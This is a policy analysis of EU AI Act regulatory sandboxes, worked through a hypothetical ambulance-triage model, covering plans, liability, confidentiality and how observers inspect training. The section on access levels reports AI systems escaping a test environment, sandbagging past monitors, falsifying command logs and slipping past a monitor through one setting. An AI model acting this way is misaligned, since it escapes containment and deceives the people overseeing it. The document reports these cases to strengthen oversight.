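The draft allows changes to the plan during the project only if both sides agree. This protects the company from repeated new demands, but it also prevents the authority from tightening a safeguard on its own. If the company refuses an extra test, the authority has to rely on the original plan's requirements, its right to request information, or its legal power to suspend. It is easier to agree at the outset on a number of extra tests that the authority may ask for.

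Mutual consent can also be slow, and the draft sets no deadline for answering a proposed change. A week's wait would cost the invented company €26,880 if the chips stood idle. One remedy is to keep the plan to a page and move technical details, such as the list of weekly tests, into an annex that two named people can change by email.

The parties can agree on an extension no later than 30 calendar days before the planned end, and they must justify it. For the invented project, the last day to do so is 7 June 2028, the Wednesday of week 22, when the silent trial still has more than two weeks to run. The parties will have to decide before they know the trial's results, so they should hold a review in week 21.

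Under the draft, the sandbox period keeps running while work is paused. A three-week pause in training would push the end of the silent trial from week 24 to week 27, after the sandbox has closed. The parties can record in advance that they consider a pause of more than a week to justify an extension. It is uncertain whether such a clause would bind an authority that later refuses one, but it would make the refusal harder to defend.

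### What the Council recommendation adds

Although the member states' recommendation of 4 December 2026 does not govern AI Act sandboxes, drafters can use it as a checklist, because it concentrates on matters outside Article 5 of the draft. According to The Brussels Times, the conditions for taking part could cover:

- eligibility criteria
- the participant's liability
- intellectual property rights
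- the protection of confidential information
- an exit strategy for putting the product on the market after testing

Most of these belong in the terms and conditions, but the exit strategy belongs in the plan. If the silent trial goes well for six weeks, the ambulance service might want to leave the system running and let dispatchers see its output. That would put an unassessed high-risk system into service. The hypothetical plan requires the company to switch the system off at the end of week 24 and complete its conformity assessment before anyone uses it on real calls.

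The recommendation also encourages cross-border sandboxes. Their agreements should set out how each country allows the experiment, how the authorities divide responsibility, and which legal and administrative arrangements apply. For example, if one of the two ambulance services were in a neighbouring country, the parties would need to know which authority could stop a trial in that service's control room.

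### What the minimum list leaves out

The draft's list would suit a project in which a company prepares documents and an official comments on them. It doesn't cover who may observe, how often, which results the company must share, or who may order a pause, all of which matter when a model is in training.

If the plan doesn't name observers, the company has to decide each time whether the person asking for access is entitled to it. The frequency of observation also affects the cost of fixing errors. Suppose the invented company introduces an error in stage 5. Observers who come every four weeks examine checkpoints 4 and 8, so they find the error after stage 8, and the company must repeat four stages from checkpoint 4 at a cost of €107,520. Observers who come every week find it after stage 5, and repeating that one stage costs €26,880.

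The draft lets the authority request additional information where its supervision requires it. But officials can't request a result they don't know exists, and a company that chooses which results to send will naturally send the good ones first. The plan should therefore require the company to send every result from an agreed set of tests, including the failures. Suspending a project requires a formal decision by the authority, which may take days to prepare, so someone also has to be able to halt the chips on a Sunday night, and the engineer on duty has to know whose instruction to follow.

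The preamble to the adopted rules also mentions the support the authority will provide, which the draft's list omits. A small company may find a promise to answer legal questions within five working days more useful than a general offer of guidance.

The draft's list is a minimum, so the parties may add all this. A possible obstacle is that authorities are supposed to keep to the common EU templates unless a project strictly requires a change. A live training run should qualify for that exception, and an annex would leave the template itself intact. Authorities can also draw on some practical experience. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, published guidelines in December 2025 after its first sandbox, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

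### A one-page plan

The invented project's plan could look like this. The research lead is the company's head of training, and the case officer is the authority's official in charge of the project.

| Item | Entry in the invented plan |
|---|---|
| Parties | The company; the national AI authority; the data protection authority; two ambulance services |
| System | Ranks ambulance calls in four urgency classes; dispatchers decide |
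| Dates | 10 January to 7 July 2028 (26 weeks), binding |
| Timetable | Weeks 1–4: data checks and first tests. Weeks 5–14: ten training stages. Weeks 15–18: final test on the second set of 6,000 calls, which the ambulance services keep sealed until then. Weeks 19–24: silent trial. Weeks 25–26: deletion of data and handover of records |
| Objective | At least 570 of 600 life-threatening calls in the top class, with no more than 1,500 of 6,000 calls there |
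| Law covered | AI Act, Articles 10, 14 and 15; data protection; medical device status |
| Personal data | 2 million transcripts, 200,000 per stage, in an isolated environment |
| Incidents | Telephone within four hours, written report within 24 |
| Observers | The case officer and one technical expert, named in Annex A |
| Weekly routine | Each stage runs from Monday 18:00 to Sunday 18:00. The company tests the checkpoint overnight, sends the results by Monday noon and discusses them with the observers at 14:00 |
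| Results shared | All scores on the first set of 6,000 calls, every failed or repeated test, and any change to the training data |
| Pause | The research lead or the case officer may order a pause of up to three days. The ambulance service's medical director may stop the silent trial at any time |
| Authority's support | Written answers to legal questions within five working days |
| Costs | No fee; the company provides 200 accelerator-hours a week for observers' tests |
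| Changes | Both sides sign changes to this page; the research lead and the case officer may change annexes by email |
| Extension | Review in week 21; agreement by 7 June 2028 |
| Exit | The company switches the system off after week 24; no use on real calls before the conformity assessment |

Under the Monday routine, the observers receive the results six hours before the next stage starts. The weekly test always uses the same 600 life-threatening calls, so the company will gradually learn which training choices raise its score on them, and the scores may come to overstate the model's ability. The sealed second set of 600 calls guards against this. If the model places 580 of the weekly calls in the top class but only 550 of the sealed ones, the lower figure is the better guide to how it would handle new calls.

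## Liability, confidentiality and later enforcement

Once the plan is agreed, the developer must still decide whether it wants officials to watch the work. Observers will learn about failed tests, trade secrets and perhaps breaches of the law, and some of this knowledge could hurt the company later. The AI Act protects participants from certain fines, but not from claims for compensation. It requires authorities to keep secrets, but contains few limits on how they may use what they learned once the project ends.

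### What the protection from fines covers

Article 57(12) of the AI Act protects sandbox participants from fines if they keep to the sandbox plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The words "in good faith" apply only to the guidance, so a company that honestly misreads advice should keep its protection, but one that breaks the plan by accident may lose it. Participants should get advice in writing, because years later they will struggle to prove what an official told them in a meeting.

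The conditions mention only "prospective providers", so a company that brings a product already on sale into the sandbox for a major change cannot be sure of the same protection. The EDPS pointed out that the draft common rules used three overlapping expressions for the terms of participation, and asked the Commission to clarify how they differ. A sandbox agreement can avoid this ambiguity by listing the documents that the participant must comply with.

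The participant is also protected from fines under another law if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on complying with it. A regulator that only receives copies of the minutes probably meets neither condition. A participant worried about a particular law has a reason to invite that law's regulator, although this brings in another official with powers over the project.

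It is doubtful that this second rule works for data protection. The EDPS notes that under Article 2(7) the AI Act leaves data protection legislation unaffected, except for Article 59. The exception does not cover Article 57(12), so a court could decide that a data protection authority may still fine a sandbox participant. The protection is therefore firmest for the AI Act and weakest for data protection law, even though a developer can hardly breach the AI Act during training and can breach data protection law on the first day.

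The protection is also limited to fines. Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that an authority can still declare that a participant has broken the law. It can also order corrections, and prosecutors keep their powers under criminal law.

### Compensation for injured people

In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove a claim. They now have to rely on national rules, most of which require proof of fault, and on the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

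That directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. A manufacturer is not liable if it shows that it had not yet put the product into service. Under the AI Act, a properly conducted real-world test does not count as putting a system into service. But the liability directive defines the term as the first use of a product in the course of a commercial activity, and courts will have to decide whether a trial in a working control room meets that definition.

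In a fault-based claim, a participant can use the sandbox plan as evidence that it took care. The plan does not bind the court, which may find that a careful developer would have done more than the authority asked. Ahern considers it sensible to ask test subjects for informed consent but does not think this solves the liability problem.

Ahern suggests that the rules could require participants to take out third-party insurance. The UK chose this approach for self-driving cars in 2018. The insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever caused the accident. Parties to a sandbox agreement can adopt a similar term themselves. They should check that the policy covers unreleased software and claims made after the project ends, since an injury may come to light late. The invented company buys €5 million of cover for claims made until July 2031, three years after its sandbox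 closes.

### Keeping secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when it is no longer needed. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Sensitive information goes to small audiences, such as the authorities, under a duty of confidentiality, while the public gets a summary of the training content.

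Developers may still hesitate because the same officials could be advising their competitors. Ahern reports that Spain tried to reassure applicants by promising "a strict regime of permanent confidentiality" for business secrets and intellectual property. Such a promise protects documents better than it protects what officials remember, since an official who has seen how one company solved a problem can't forget the solution when a rival asks about it. A participant could therefore ask that its case officer not advise direct competitors for a year.

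Under Article 5(3) of the European Commission's draft rules, the participant identifies, to the best of its ability, which information in the sandbox plan might be confidential. Under Article 6(6), authorities may publish key findings from the exit report, and information that the plan does not mark as confidential "shall be presumed to be available for disclosure". The preamble to the adopted rules, in Europalov, refers to the duty of confidentiality under Article 78 but does not mention this presumption, so participants should check the adopted Article 6 before they sign.

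A presumption of this kind suits training badly. The parties sign the plan before the run starts, but many secrets emerge during it, such as the mixture of data that finally worked. The presumption could not override Article 78, which ranks above the common rules. But trade secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and a missing mark would give a rival an argument. A plan can reduce the risk by marking categories of information in advance:

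> The make-up of the training data, the settings of the training run, all checkpoints, and scores on individual calls are confidential. The aims of the project, the legal questions and the authority's answers are not confidential. New information is confidential until the research lead and the case officer agree otherwise.

Companies may be tempted to mark everything secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade secrecy claims as a difficulty for enforcing the AI Act, even though Article 78 protects legitimate ones. An authority that receives 300 pages marked secret can't tell which pages matter, and is more likely to make a mistake with the important ones.

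Model weights, the parameters that training produces, need stronger protection than a confidentiality mark, because anyone who copies the file can run the model and compensation cannot undo a leak. The best protection is for the authority to run its tests on the company's machines and never hold a copy. The invented company started from a published model, so only its own checkpoints are secret. These may also contain traces of emergency calls.

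The parties can borrow the Act's sequence for access to source code. Under *Article 74*, market surveillance authorities get access to a high-risk system's code only on a reasoned request. They must need the code to judge whether the system complies, and must first have exhausted testing and auditing based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

Members of the public may request the authority's files under freedom of information laws. These laws normally exempt commercial secrets, but in some countries a strong public interest can override the exemption. The AI Office and the EDPS follow the EU's own access rules, which generally require them to consult a company before releasing its documents, unless it is already clear whether the documents should be released. A national sandbox agreement can require the same consultation and give the company, for example, ten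 working days to object.

### Using observations against the participant

The AI Act does not forbid an authority from using what it learned in a sandbox in a later investigation. The protection from fines covers conduct under the plan, but not the product the company later sells. newmoney reports that under the adopted rules, sandbox documents do not release providers from their legal duties.

Under the European Commission's draft, if a market surveillance authority investigates the system after release and asks for information, the sandbox authority must supply it in addition to the exit report. The two authorities will often be the same organisation. Spain's AI agency, for example, both supervises the market and runs the sandbox.

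Suppose that in week 10 of the invented project, the observers see that checkpoint 5 ranks strokes too low when callers have a strong accent. The company puts the tool on sale in 2029 without fixing this. The authority's notes then show that the company knew. Under the Act, the size of a fine depends partly on intention and negligence, so the notes could increase it. Injured patients might also ask a court to order disclosure of the notes.

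A rule obliging the authority to ignore such notes would be hard to defend. Patients would be at risk from a fault that officials already knew about, and companies could use a sandbox to stop the authority from using unfavourable evidence. But free use also has drawbacks. Ahern expects some companies to stay away for fear of what regulators will find when they look closely, and those that take part may leave their worst results out of the weekly report.

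An authority can reduce this conflict by separating its advisers from its enforcers. The advisers keep their notes in a file that the enforcers cannot open, and the enforcers must request specific information in writing. The authority logs each request and tells the company about it, unless a warning would endanger the investigation. Officials who advised a company take no part in deciding whether to fine it. If the advisers see an immediate danger to people, they tell the enforcers without waiting for a request.

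European aviation law has a comparable arrangement. Airlines and crews must report safety problems, and member states generally may not start proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from those reports, except in cases such as gross negligence. The AI Act has no such rule, and a sandbox agreement cannot create a full equivalent. Article 57(11) preserves the authority's supervisory powers, and if the adopted rules keep the duty to answer enforcers' requests, no contract can remove it. The agreement can regulate how information passes between the two teams, but cannot guarantee that none will. Keeping the teams separate is also difficult in a small authority, where one engineer may be the only person who understands the system.

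Information can reach other authorities too. The EDPS notes that Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request documentation on high-risk systems. An authority that suspends a project must inform the AI Office, and newmoney reports that it must give its reasons without undue delay.

### Reusing personal data

Besides the requirements of public interest, isolation and deletion, the text in the European Commission's *Article 59* sets several conditions for reusing personal data that affect how a training run works:

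- anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data would not be enough to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems
- the participant monitors for high risks to the people in the data and can respond promptly, if necessary by stopping the processing
- only authorised people have access to the data, and nobody shares personal data created in the sandbox outside it
- the processing does not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people in the data
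- the participant logs the processing and keeps a detailed description of how and why it trained and tested the system

The invented company has to show that it needs real transcripts. It could train a small model on transcripts without names and addresses and compare the results. If the scores are the same, it must use the redacted transcripts.

The duty to stop can be met only if someone notices the problem and is able to act on it. Each Monday the company gives the new checkpoint the opening lines of 1,000 training transcripts and counts how often it completes them with a caller's real details. If it does so even once, the engineer on duty halts the run and cuts its access to the transcripts. The one-page plan lets only the research lead and the case officer order a pause, so the parties should add the data protection authority's official. After a halt, the company may have to go back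 to an earlier checkpoint.

A checkpoint that can reproduce callers' details may itself contain personal data created in the sandbox. Because of the ban on sharing, the company should not send the checkpoint to an external laboratory, and outside testers have to test it in the isolated environment.

WilmerHale's law firm briefing *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) singles out the ban on decisions affecting the people in the data as particularly challenging. A company can comply with the ban while training on old records, but not in a live trial where the system influences how the ambulance service treats a caller. The invented company avoids the problem by keeping its trial silent. If dispatchers acted on the rankings, the company would need another legal basis for processing the live calls.

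The European Commission's *Recital 140*, from the Act's preamble, presents Article 59 as a legal basis under the GDPR and leaves data controllers' other duties in force. Callers therefore keep their data protection rights, such as asking the ambulance service for a copy of their data. The Act provides no such legal basis for projects outside Article 59, such as a tool for ranking job applicants.

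In its comments of 6 March 2026, the EDPS asked the Commission to state this expressly. It also wanted sandbox plans to list the categories of personal data and the safeguards. Finally, it wanted the rules to clarify that AI authorities and other regulators should consult each other, particularly since an AI authority can suspend a project over risks to fundamental rights. The adopted preamble partly reflects the last request by adding that authorities supervising fundamental rights should be associated with a project where appropriate. It does not include the sentence about the legal basis.

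### A wrongly ranked call

At 21:40 on Tuesday 30 May 2028, in week 21 of the invented project, a woman calls an ambulance because her husband is slurring his words. The system puts the call in the third of its four urgency classes. Dispatchers are not supposed to see the rankings, but an update the company installed that afternoon has switched on the display at one desk. The dispatcher there trusts the ranking and sends an ambulance 50 minutes later than she otherwise would have. The man has had a stroke and never regains the use of his right arm.

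The family will probably sue the ambulance service, because its dispatcher made the decision. Suppose a court awards €900,000. The service pays, then claims 70% (€630,000) from the company under their contract, because the company's update caused the fault. That is more than twice the €268,800 the company spent on chips for all ten training stages, so without insurance the company might go bankrupt. The family could also sue the company directly, but would have to prove fault or persuade the court that the Product Liability Directive covers a trial. The authority owes nothing unless national law makes it liable for its own mistakes, for example if it carelessly approved the update.

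The national AI authority may be able to fine the company, which accidentally broke the plan's rule that dispatchers do not see the rankings. The Act treats a real-world test as separate from putting a system into service only while the test meets the conditions. The authority could therefore argue that the company put a high-risk system into service without a conformity assessment, months after those duties began to apply. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for small firms it is the lower of the two, so this company, with a turnover of €6 million, faces at most €180,000. The authority might well issue only a warning, because the Act asks it to use its discretion to support innovation.

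The data protection authority approved a silent trial, so it can argue that its guidance did not cover a visible ranking that affected a patient. The medical devices regulator advised only on whether the tool is a device, which may not count as active supervision. The ambulance service signed the plan, but it is a user of the system, and the protection from fines is written for providers.

The people and bodies that need to know are:

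| Who | Told by | When |
|---|---|---|
| National AI authority | The company | Immediately once a link to the system is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the injury at the latest (10 if the patient dies) |
| Data protection authority | The company and the ambulance service | The same day, as a condition of Article 59 has failed; within 72 hours by law if personal data also leaked |
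| Medical devices regulator | The company | Without delay, if the system is a device |
| Insurers | The company and the ambulance service | As soon as the policies require |
| The patient and his family | The ambulance service | As national health law requires |
| AI Office | The national AI authority | Without undue delay, if it suspends the trial or the project |

The plan requires a telephone call within four hours if call data leaks or checkpoints are misused, but not if a ranking appears on a dispatcher's screen. The parties should add that case before the trial starts. They should also agree who will tell the family about the system's part in the delay, because the AI Act requires a report to the authority, not to the injured person.

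### Whether the protection is too thin or too generous

Ahern argues that companies get too little in return for the scrutiny. Once official technical standards are ready, a company that applies them will get a presumption that its product complies, without a regulator observing its work. Sandbox participants get no such presumption. Companies can also run their own real-world tests under Article 60 or pay a private testing service. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence from advisers that larger firms may rely on lawyers and conformity assessment instead of joining a sandbox, and considers the lack of greater liability protection a failure to balance the interests properly.

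The opposing argument is that removing fines leaves the people affected by the experiments less protected. Fines deter companies even when no victim sues. Without them, enforcement depends more on injured people, who have to discover that an AI system played a part, prove it and then collect from a company that may have little money. The stroke patient's family might never learn about the ranking on the screen. Ahern also describes the risk that some authorities will attract companies by becoming known as lenient.

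Commentators on financial sandboxes have long disagreed about whether regulators should relax rules for participants. The member states' recommendation of December 2026 allows temporary exemptions in other fields, and Divissenko thinks the proposal behind it could help build a shared European culture of innovation. Exemptions are harder to justify for AI Act sandboxes, because the rules they would relax protect health and fundamental rights.

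Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. Some studies link financial sandboxes to higher venture investment, while policymakers report mixed effects on competition. Financial firms often need a licence before they can trade, so help from the regulator can let them start selling sooner. Most developers of high-risk AI assess their own products, so a sandbox may save them less time.

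During training, the protection from fines makes little difference to companies or the public, because few of the Act's duties apply and the system does not yet affect anyone's treatment. The disagreement matters most for live trials, where compulsory insurance would answer more of both objections than a change to the rules on fines. An injured person could collect from an insurer that is able to pay, and the company would pay a known premium instead of facing a possibly ruinous claim. However, insurers have little experience to base that premium on and might charge start-ups more than they can afford. A state could subsidise the cover for small firms, but taxpayers would then carry part of the risk.

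## Choosing the observers and deciding what they may see

The one-page plan for the invented project names two observers, a case officer and a technical expert. Whether they notice a problem depends on what they know and what the company lets them see, so the authority should choose the observers and decide their access together. Access to a training log doesn't help an official who cannot read it, and an experienced engineer who receives only a summary can do little more than check the arithmetic.

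### The skills an observer needs

The technical expert must know training well enough to ask what a report leaves out. Suppose the invented company announces that its model now puts 572 of the 600 life-threatening calls in the top class, up from 565 the week before. This exceeds the target of 570, but a gain of seven calls could be chance. The expert would check whether the model had put more calls of every kind in the top class, and ask how many versions the company tried that week before it picked this one.

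The observers need to understand emergency calls as well as engineering. Relatives of stroke patients sometimes say that the person seems drunk, and an experienced dispatcher would think of testing such calls when an engineer might not. The ambulance services could lend a dispatcher, but they are partners in the project and want the tool to work, so it would be better to get a few hours of advice from a dispatcher in another region. The case officer has to know what the plan allows, question people without putting them on the defensive, and write notes that a successor can still use a year later.

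Few people have the technical skills to observe these projects, and AI companies can pay them far more than a public authority can. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* suggests that governments compete by offering work in the public interest and real decision-making authority. An authority that can't recruit enough experts will have to borrow them, and many candidates will have worked for an AI company or hope to do so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, argues that excluding everyone with such ties would be impractical because the pool is so small. It favours having evaluators disclose and manage their conflicts of interest instead.

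### How nuclear and bank regulators place their staff

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Under changes the NRC (2026) announced in March, every operating plant keeps at least two. Nuclear Engineering International reports 95 operating reactors. These are at a little over 50 sites, so the country needs at least 100 or so resident inspectors. 10 CFR 50.70 requires the plant's operator to provide an office with full access to the facility, where nobody can see or overhear the inspector. AI observers working on a company's premises need the same privacy to call their own managers.

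Resident inspectors live near the plant for years, so the NRC limits how long they stay. The limit was seven years from 1997 until September 2025, when the Commission raised it to ten. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the old limit forced inspectors to move house at least every seven years. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) extended the ten-year limit to resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities.

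The staff who proposed the change thought other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog. The NRC inspection manual chapter *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* lists several. Resident inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Their managers talk to them several times a week, watch them at work once a year where possible, and assess their objectivity in the annual appraisal. Senior managers also ask the plants for feedback. The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, so an inspector who treats the operator as an enemy is not objective either.

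It is hard to tell how well these safeguards work. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports the worst rating, red, on the measure of whether inspectors gained experience at other sites. The NRC attributes the rating to the government shutdown late that year and expects a recovery. Staffing is a longer-running problem. Seven resident offices fell below 90% of their planned staff in 2025, and nine did in 2024 (Aird, 2025), even though an advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, offers eligible resident inspectors an extra 15% of basic pay. The Commission lengthened the tours because of this shortage, but nobody has yet shown that inspectors stay as independent for ten years as for seven.

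The NRC's 2026 reforms cut routine inspection hours by about 38%, and its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are sufficient. Plants pay for inspections through fees. According to an NRC staff paper, when resident inspectors work at another plant, that plant pays for their time. In an EU sandbox, the authority normally pays for extra visits to a small company from its own budget.

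Bank regulators use larger teams. Charnock and colleagues note that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, keeps examiners permanently on site at institutions with assets over $500 billion. Since October 2025, the OCC (2025) has divided its supervisors into three units by bank size. The OCC reports more than 2,000 examiners on its *Examinations* page and more than 2,500 on another page. Both totals include the examiners of small banks, who visit periodically.

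The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has generally moved the examiner in charge of a large bank to another post after about five years. US law also bars some senior examiners, for one year after they leave the regulator, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. These rules protect examiners from the bank's influence but not from pressure from their own superiors. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision division from nearly 500 posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in early 2026, senators questioned the official responsible about reported removals of bank examiners.

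### Keeping observers independent in a short project

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator starts to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Observers may be lenient with a company because they hope to work there, or because they spend their days with its staff and gradually adopt their assumptions. A six-month sandbox leaves less time for either to develop than a ten-year posting does.

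Sandboxes have a different weakness because the observers also advise the company. An official who recommended a way of filtering the training data in week 3 will be reluctant to conclude in week 12 that the filter caused the errors. Observers also depend on the company's engineers to explain unusual log entries, and may accept a plausible explanation because checking it would take a day.

Rotating observers would do more harm than good in a project this short, because each replacement would have to learn the system. Charnock and colleagues suggest that people from the evaluator's own organisation who don't work at the company should periodically review the findings. The invented authority does this in weeks 8 and 14, when a colleague who has never met the team spends four hours reading the observers' notes and the raw results and lists the questions she would have asked. The technical expert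 also agrees not to take paid work from the company or its direct competitors for a year after the project. A longer ban would protect independence better but make recruitment harder.

### Six levels of access

Observers can do anything from reading the company's reports to working almost like its employees. More access lets them find more problems, but it also takes more staff time and raises the risk of leaks. Brundage (2026) proposes a related scale for audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Its four levels of assurance range from time-limited audits to continuous verification.

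Written reports are the easiest form of access to provide. A careful reader can find weaknesses in the company's methods, such as a test that is too easy or a measure that changes from week to week, but not what the company has overlooked or left out. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal AI agents' activity escaped monitoring. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues explain that OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on the cybersecurity tests involved. A reader could not have found that gap from the overall percentage.

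At a scheduled demonstration, observers watch staff carry out a procedure and ask questions. They can find out whether the engineer on duty knows how to halt the chips, which they can't learn from a written procedure. But the company chooses what to show, and ten calls that it has picked and put in order are poor evidence about the other 5,990 in a test set. Observers learn more if they bring their own calls.

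Observers with query access to checkpoints can send inputs of their choice to saved copies of the model and study its answers. They can test for faults the company did not consider, and compare checkpoints to see when a fault appeared. During one phase of training OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which it remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. Someone who tested only the finished model would not have seen this rise. Charnock and colleagues add that checkpoint access is fairly cheap for developers to provide, because they can use the same kind of interface as for a released model while training continues.

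Querying a model shows what it does but seldom why, and a capable model may behave differently under test. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could deliberately underperform in ways that evaded monitors built to detect this. The hypothetical triage tool is far simpler, so its observers should worry more about asking the wrong questions than about deliberate underperformance.

Read access to training logs and data records lets observers trace a fault to its cause. The logs record the settings, interruptions and abandoned attempts, and the data records list what went into each stage. Anthropic discovered that a technical error had led it to reward a model partly on its private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such training can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, and an outsider who tested only the model's answers might never have noticed the error. In the invented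 project, observers might learn from the records that one ambulance service supplied nearly all the stroke calls, so the model had learned little about how people in the other region describe a stroke.

Records can also be incomplete or false. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They also found signs in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed that agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their commands. Observers should therefore compare a sample of the log with an independent record, such as the chip provider's bill.

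By attending meetings, observers can learn how the company makes decisions and whether staff have doubts that never reach the reports. An engineer might mention on Monday that she excluded a batch of calls because the scores looked odd. But people may hold back when an official is in the room, or move the real discussion to a channel the official cannot see. Observers may also hear about unrelated products and employees' personal affairs. The invented plan avoids much of this by inviting them to one meeting a week about one project.

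Employee-like access includes a company laptop, internal message channels, and permission to test live systems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the agents' traffic appear not to come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the monitoring skipped it. METR considered this flaw very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found that the system was not monitoring subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work. Anthropic fixed that bug in less than 24 hours.

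Even evaluators on site miss what they lack the time or permission to examine. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved in the incident and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Close daily contact also increases the risk of regulatory capture. The invented authority does not give its observers employee-like access. Because the project concerns one modest system, they can check most of what matters through reports, demonstrations, checkpoint queries, logs and the Monday meeting. They accept that they may miss a problem that staff discuss only among themselves.

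### The seven questions in GovAI's paper

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its embedded assessors should settle before an assessment starts. They wrote for frontier developers and focused on the risks of these companies using their own AI agents internally.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) | All three at a minimum, and more areas later |
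| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers; the company gives reasons for any refusal |
| How long does the assessment last? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuous | Continuous; flexible periods as an interim measure |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, unannounced | Ongoing, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
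| Which terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree all four in advance; evaluators control their reports, and their pay does not depend on the findings |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter; the company may remove only sensitive information and publishes its response |
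| Who hears about serious concerns? | No set procedure, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, the government | A named senior employee, then the board; the government as a later addition |

The case for continuous assessment is that findings go out of date as companies change their models and safeguards. A fixed deadline can also discourage evaluators from pursuing a surprise. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site at OpenAI and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and the AI models that helped them cost roughly $400,000 to run. Only two embedded assessments of a frontier developer's internal systems have taken place, one a small pilot and the other an investigation of a single incident. The recommendation to assess continuously therefore rests on limited experience with AI and on comparisons with industries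 such as banking and nuclear power.

A sandbox for a small company can adopt some of this advice directly. The rule that the company must justify a refusal is easy to copy, but the standard of equal access is not, because a small company may have no internal risk assessor to be equal to. The invented plan's Annex A names the data protection authority's official as a third observer, as well as the case officer and the expert, and says what they may see:

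> The observers may see any record of the project's data, training and tests, and may query every checkpoint on the company's machines. If the company refuses a request, the research lead gives the reason in writing within one working day.

Charnock and colleagues see advantages in unannounced assessments, because the company cannot tidy up beforehand, but warn that they may be costly and hard to organise. Observers in a sandbox can get much of the benefit by keeping their choice of tests secret. The invented company knows the expert will test a checkpoint on Monday afternoon, but not whether she will choose children's calls, bad telephone lines or strokes.

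Disclosure and escalation work differently when a regulator is involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood Research report except an agreed description of the scope and terms, which explains why Charnock and colleagues want a narrower right to remove information. In a sandbox, the AI Act's confidentiality rules govern what the authority may publish. The escalation procedure can also be shorter, because sandbox observers report to a body with legal powers.

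### Permanent supervision and whole-laboratory inspection

Wills wants governments to supervise frontier developers permanently, much as they supervise banks. Officials would have broad powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. A law would ban certain activities, such as training a frontier model above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials would read regular reports, request more detail when something concerned them, and observe internal meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices between companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

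Permanent supervisors would not all need desks at the company. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, and most of the evidence about a training run is digital, so supervisors could review it remotely. The main exception is tests that need the model weights, which should stay on the company's machines.

Whole-laboratory inspection would cover everything a developer does, whereas a sandbox follows one project. Charnock and colleagues move in this direction when they suggest that embedded assessments should later include training practices and the security of model weights. They also mention possible future commitments to slow AI development. If a company promised to limit the computing power it used for training, an inspector who saw only one project could not tell whether the company was running a larger one in another data centre. Broad access might also uncover risks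 that nobody had thought to look for.

Cost is one objection. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest US banking groups. Teams of that size at five frontier developers would require 75 to 100 specialists, and a single sandbox may struggle to find even one. The proposal is affordable only because few companies train frontier models, and a state could not supervise every maker of recruitment software this way.

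Protecting companies' secrets is harder. Wills acknowledges that supervisors who hold several companies' secrets would become a target for hackers. Charnock and colleagues propose company-managed devices, checks on the notes that evaluators take away, and physical separation from work outside the assessment. They argue that evaluators with long enough cooling-off periods could be less risky in some respects than employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately. But physical separation is impossible in a whole-laboratory inspection, because no work is outside its scope. Companies would have to rely more on vetting and cooling-off periods, which are less effective against an inspector who remembers a valuable idea.

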